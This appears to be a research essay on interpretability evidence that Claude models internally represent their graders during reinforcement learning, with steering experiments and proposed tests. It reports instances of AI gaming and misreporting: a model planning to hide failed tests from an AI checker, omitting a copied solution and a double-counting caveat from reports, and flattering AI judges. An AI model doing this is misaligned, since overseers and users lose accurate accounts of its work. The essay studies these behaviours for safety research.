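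The 5% is an average over training and could be too low or too high. If a model represents its grader at 1% of the tokens in an episode, a random sample of 50 tokens would include at least one of them only 40% of the time, so the search would miss most such episodes. On the other hand, if the verbalizer and classifier together produce a false positive on one token in 1,000, and one false positive is enough to flag an episode, the search would flag 4.9% of episodes even if the model never represented a grader.

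Anthropic does not trust the method to give precise rates, though other early experiments gave it some confidence that the signs are not just hallucinations. A related search in Mythos Preview suggests that false alarms can be rare. Anthropic found unspoken signs that the model suspected a test in only seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* gives three possible readings of the Opus 4.8 figures. The activations may reflect real reasoning about graders that developers miss when they monitor only written reasoning. They may merely correlate with concepts related to grading, in which case the verbalizer can't make up for what the written reasoning leaves out. Or the awareness may be real but mostly harmless, at least in current models. Another objection in the essay is that the AI judges come largely from the same family as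 the model they assess, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

The essay compares the 0.5% rate of exploitative awareness with the 0.1% rate of written speculation, and infers that exploitation is more common inside the model than in its visible reasoning. It acknowledges that the comparison is loose. The two figures come from different samples and judging methods, so their ratio is a poor measure of how much the written reasoning leaves out.

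Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better overall than earlier models despite the trend. But Mythos Preview, which Anthropic asked to review a draft of the assessment, pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested whether the model games its training. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be ideal.

### Where awareness appears in Mythos 5

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, released in June, are the same network with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair contains the most detailed study of grader awareness. The researchers studied another version of the network, which they say differs from the released one in ways that could significantly change the results.

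Anthropic divided the coding environments used in RL into two sets, according to the risk that the model would exploit an AI grader. In the high-risk environments, the model's reward depends on another AI's judgment of its behavior. A flattering summary of the model's own work might sway an AI judge, but it wouldn't change the result of a unit test.

The researchers again ran the verbalizer on fifty random tokens per episode. A Claude model then read the descriptions and a summary of the episode, and classified any unspoken awareness of a grader as nominal or exploitative. Awareness was nominal if the model in the episode only represented that a grader existed, and exploitative if it considered how the grader would interpret its actions. Most of the awareness was nominal. Both kinds were considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only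 there.

In another transcript, the model worked on code whose version history contained the finished solution. The task did not forbid consulting it. The model copied from the solution and justified its choice as ordinary engineering. The verbalizer's output described reasoning that had to look like good practice and not just like matching the grader. The model did not mention the solution in its final report to the user.

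To check the verbalizer, Anthropic built five probes from pairs of short prompts. For one of them, the difference is

v = a(graded prompt) − a(plain prompt),

where a is the model's activation at the colon that ends the prompt. The plain prompt is "The Assistant is writing code:", and the graded prompt adds that this happens during training and that a grade for correctness will follow. The probe's reading at any token is the cosine similarity between v and h − h̄, where h is the activation at that token and h̄ is the average over all the tokens collected. Readings were higher in the high-risk environments than in the low-risk ones. Within the high-risk environments, they were higher in the transcripts that the verbalizer had identified as grader-aware.

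This agreement makes it less likely that the pattern is an artifact of the verbalizer. The probes and the verbalizer could still both be responding to something else that high-risk tasks have in common, such as detailed conduct instructions that resemble a marking scheme. The two methods agreed less well when Anthropic used them to measure whether Mythos 5 suspected it was being tested, with correlations that were positive but small. Sparse autoencoders again failed to detect grader awareness.

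Awareness was low in transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for real coding work. So writing code is not enough to make the model represent a grader, and something specific to the training environments must trigger the representation.

Awareness also grew during training, mainly in the high-risk environments. Exploitative awareness rose, and nominal awareness rose more. A separate monitor, which was given only the model's written reasoning, flagged references to guidelines or instructions that were not in the task. It flagged far fewer episodes than the verbalizer, but the rate at which it flagged them also rose.

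### Subtracting the grader direction

To test whether the representation affects behavior, Anthropic steered the model away from it. The researchers computed a difference like v at every layer and subtracted a small multiple of it while the model worked:

h_l ← h_l − α v_l,

where l is the layer and α sets the strength. A single scaling factor applies to all the layers, chosen so that a strength of 1 corresponds to the average size of activations in the middle layer. The researchers kept the strength low enough that the quality of the output hardly suffered. In similar experiments on Opus 4.8's awareness of being tested, Anthropic had used a strength of 0.10, which measurably degraded the output. For the matching experiments on Mythos 5, it used 0.01.

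The researchers used three grader vectors, each from a different prompt. One prompt described the assistant as writing code that "will be graded", another as exploiting its AI judge, and the third as using a style that explicitly exploits an AI judge. They took a control vector from the difference between "The train arrived at the station." and "The train left the station."

They tested the vectors on a random sample of the high-risk environments and measured three habits they believed the graders encouraged. The model often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, and said that it was following the user's instructions. Steering against grader awareness made all three less common in the text addressed to the user.

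Steering also lowered the reward the model earned for its behavior in these environments, and the most specifically targeted vector lowered it most. The content of the solutions and the model's approach to the tasks seemed to change much less than the presentation, though Anthropic did not quantify this. Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned behavior.

Changing the representation in Mythos 5 changed what the model wrote and how much reward it earned. A probe alone could not have shown this, because it might have found a representation that had no effect. In CoinRun, for example, the critic predicted reward, but the policy did not use its predictions.

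More controls would strengthen the result. Anthropic used only one control pair in this experiment, and in its other steering experiments control pairs sometimes had effects of their own. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that one control vector reduced written mentions of testing about as much as the vectors meant to reduce them. In Mythos 5, Anthropic found that some control vectors changed misaligned behavior about as much as a vector for awareness of being tested did. The larger drop in reward from the most targeted grader vector is therefore useful evidence, because a general disturbance would not obviously produce it.

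The vectors may also represent more than awareness of a grader. Anthropic cites a finding by Aranguri and Bloom that one of its test-awareness vectors may affect how conversational and friendly the model is. One of the grader prompts mentions style, so subtracting its vector might change the model's style directly.

Researchers could check this by applying the same vectors to real coding sessions, where grader awareness is low. If the three habits became rarer there by a similar proportion, the vectors would probably be acting on style and not through awareness of the grader. Another option is to remove only as much of the direction as is present:

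h_l ← h_l − (h_l · u_l) u_l,

where u_l is v_l scaled to length 1. This leaves an activation unchanged if it has no component along the direction, whereas subtracting a fixed amount pushes it the opposite way.

### Beliefs about the grader or a trained cue

Even if steering made the habits less common by reducing grader awareness, the model might not be seeking reward. Training in the high-risk environments may have taught it to declare its compliance whenever a task looks like one of them. The representation of a grader would then act as a cue for a fixed habit. Alternatively, the model may declare its compliance because it expects the grader to reward that. Only the second explanation involves reward-seeking, but steering against grader awareness would have the same effect in both cases.

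The drop in reward does not distinguish between them either. If an AI judge awards points for declarations of compliance, anything that removes the declarations will lower the score, including deleting them by hand after the model has finished.

Anthropic also made some training prompts look more like real use by making the user's message more realistic and adding parts of the software that surrounds the model in deployment. The habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly. So, as Anthropic concludes, the habits must also depend on features of the prompt other than those that trigger grader awareness. This result fits well with the idea that the model learned to respond to a collection of cues, but it does not rule out reward-seeking, which can coexist with such habits.

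| Intervention | Expected result if awareness is a cue for habits | Expected result if beliefs about the grader guide behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress grader awareness | Fewer declarations, less reward | Fewer declarations, less reward |
| Teach the model that graders penalize declarations | Little change | Fewer declarations |
| Steer toward grader awareness on a task where the model believes the grader wants terse answers | More declarations | Shorter answers |

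Anthropic carried out only the first of these. It notes that steering toward grader awareness and looking for more exploitative behavior would directly test whether that awareness makes the model generally more inclined to exploit graders.

A better test would combine steering with the contrasting documents that Højmark and colleagues used to teach two copies of a model opposite beliefs about its grader. Researchers could measure the gap between the copies' behavior before and after suppressing the grader direction in both. If the gap shrank much more than with control vectors, the direction would be part of how beliefs about the grader affect behavior. If the gap stayed the same while both copies made fewer declarations, the direction would look more like a cue.

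Some transcripts show a model acting on its beliefs about a grader. For example, Opus 4.8 inferred a scoring formula specific to its task and optimized for it, so a fixed habit is an unlikely explanation. But speculation about graders was rare, and a model may pursue a high score only because it was prompted to.

A grader can also be unrelated to reward. During internal use of Opus 4.8, the software around the model used another AI to check whether the tests had passed before letting the model stop. Anthropic reports that the model read the script behind this check and decided that the grader was wrong. It then planned to avoid the word "failed" and to write enough passing results to push earlier failures out of the grader's view. The model was trying to get past a check within the task so that it could finish, and its representation of the grader concerned that check rather than a reward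 from training.

A model can also be aware of a grader and decline to exploit it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes a search for deliberate underperformance on dangerous-capability tests. The search found sixteen transcripts in which the model found a way to score more points but decided not to use it, reasoning that doing so would game the evaluation or be meaningless given the purpose of the task. These cases do not show how often the model declines, because the search selected unusual transcripts.

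The white-box analysis of Opus 5 gives examples of unspoken grader awareness but no rates, and it does not repeat the steering experiment. Anthropic ran the verbalizer mainly on transcripts from an early snapshot that its monitoring had flagged as concerning. The first recurring theme Anthropic listed was that the model represented the task as graded. In an expense audit, for example, the model identified two overlapping rules that would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap, while the verbalizer produced "the grader likely won't care". The final report contained the double-counted total without the note.

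In behavioral tests, Opus 5 wrote significantly less reasoning about how to please a grader than the models Anthropic compared it with. This could mean that it considers graders less, or only that it writes about them less. Counting cases of unspoken awareness of graders in Opus 5, using the same method as for Mythos 5, would help show which is true.

### Whether RL created the representation

The rise in awareness during Mythos 5's training suggests that RL strengthened it, but the study has no comparison with a version trained without RL. The direction probably does not depend on RL, because the prompts used to derive the vectors are ordinary English sentences, and a pretrained model presumably has different representations for code that will be graded and code that won't. RL may have taught the model to activate this representation when the prompt does not mention grading, and to connect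 it to particular ways of writing.

The rise could also have occurred without the representation earning reward. A more capable model may be better at recognizing training environments. Later snapshots may also write differently, and the verbalizer reads activations from the model's own text. If training makes declarations of compliance more common, the verbalizer may find graders more often because such sentences sound as if the writer expects an assessment. To rule out this second explanation, researchers could give every snapshot the same finished transcripts and compare the activations.

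Fine-tuning on samples that discuss graders could presumably produce a similar representation. After such fine-tuning, Højmark and colleagues' versions of gpt-oss-120b responded to new beliefs about graders, although nobody looked for the representation in the models' activations. But Mythos 5 almost never writes about its grader in these environments, so copying such passages from its own rollouts is unlikely to explain most of its grader awareness.

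Reward-weighted imitation could still strengthen the grader representation even if the text never mentions it. If the representation helps produce a declaration of compliance and the judge rewards that declaration, raising the text's log-likelihood can also strengthen the representation. This applies to both filtering and policy gradients when the model learns from its own fresh samples. A different model trained to imitate the same text might learn to make the declarations without learning the representation, because the text can be produced without it.

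Researchers could test this with two copies of the model from before RL. They would fine-tune one on the late snapshot's highest-scoring rollouts from the high-risk environments and train the other by expert iteration in those environments. Both copies should end up making declarations as often as the late snapshot does. If the first copy also showed unspoken grader awareness, and suppressing that awareness made declarations rarer, imitating the text would be enough to produce both the representation and its influence on declarations. If only the second copy showed both results, the model would have to learn from its own rewarded samples, but a policy gradient would not be necessary.
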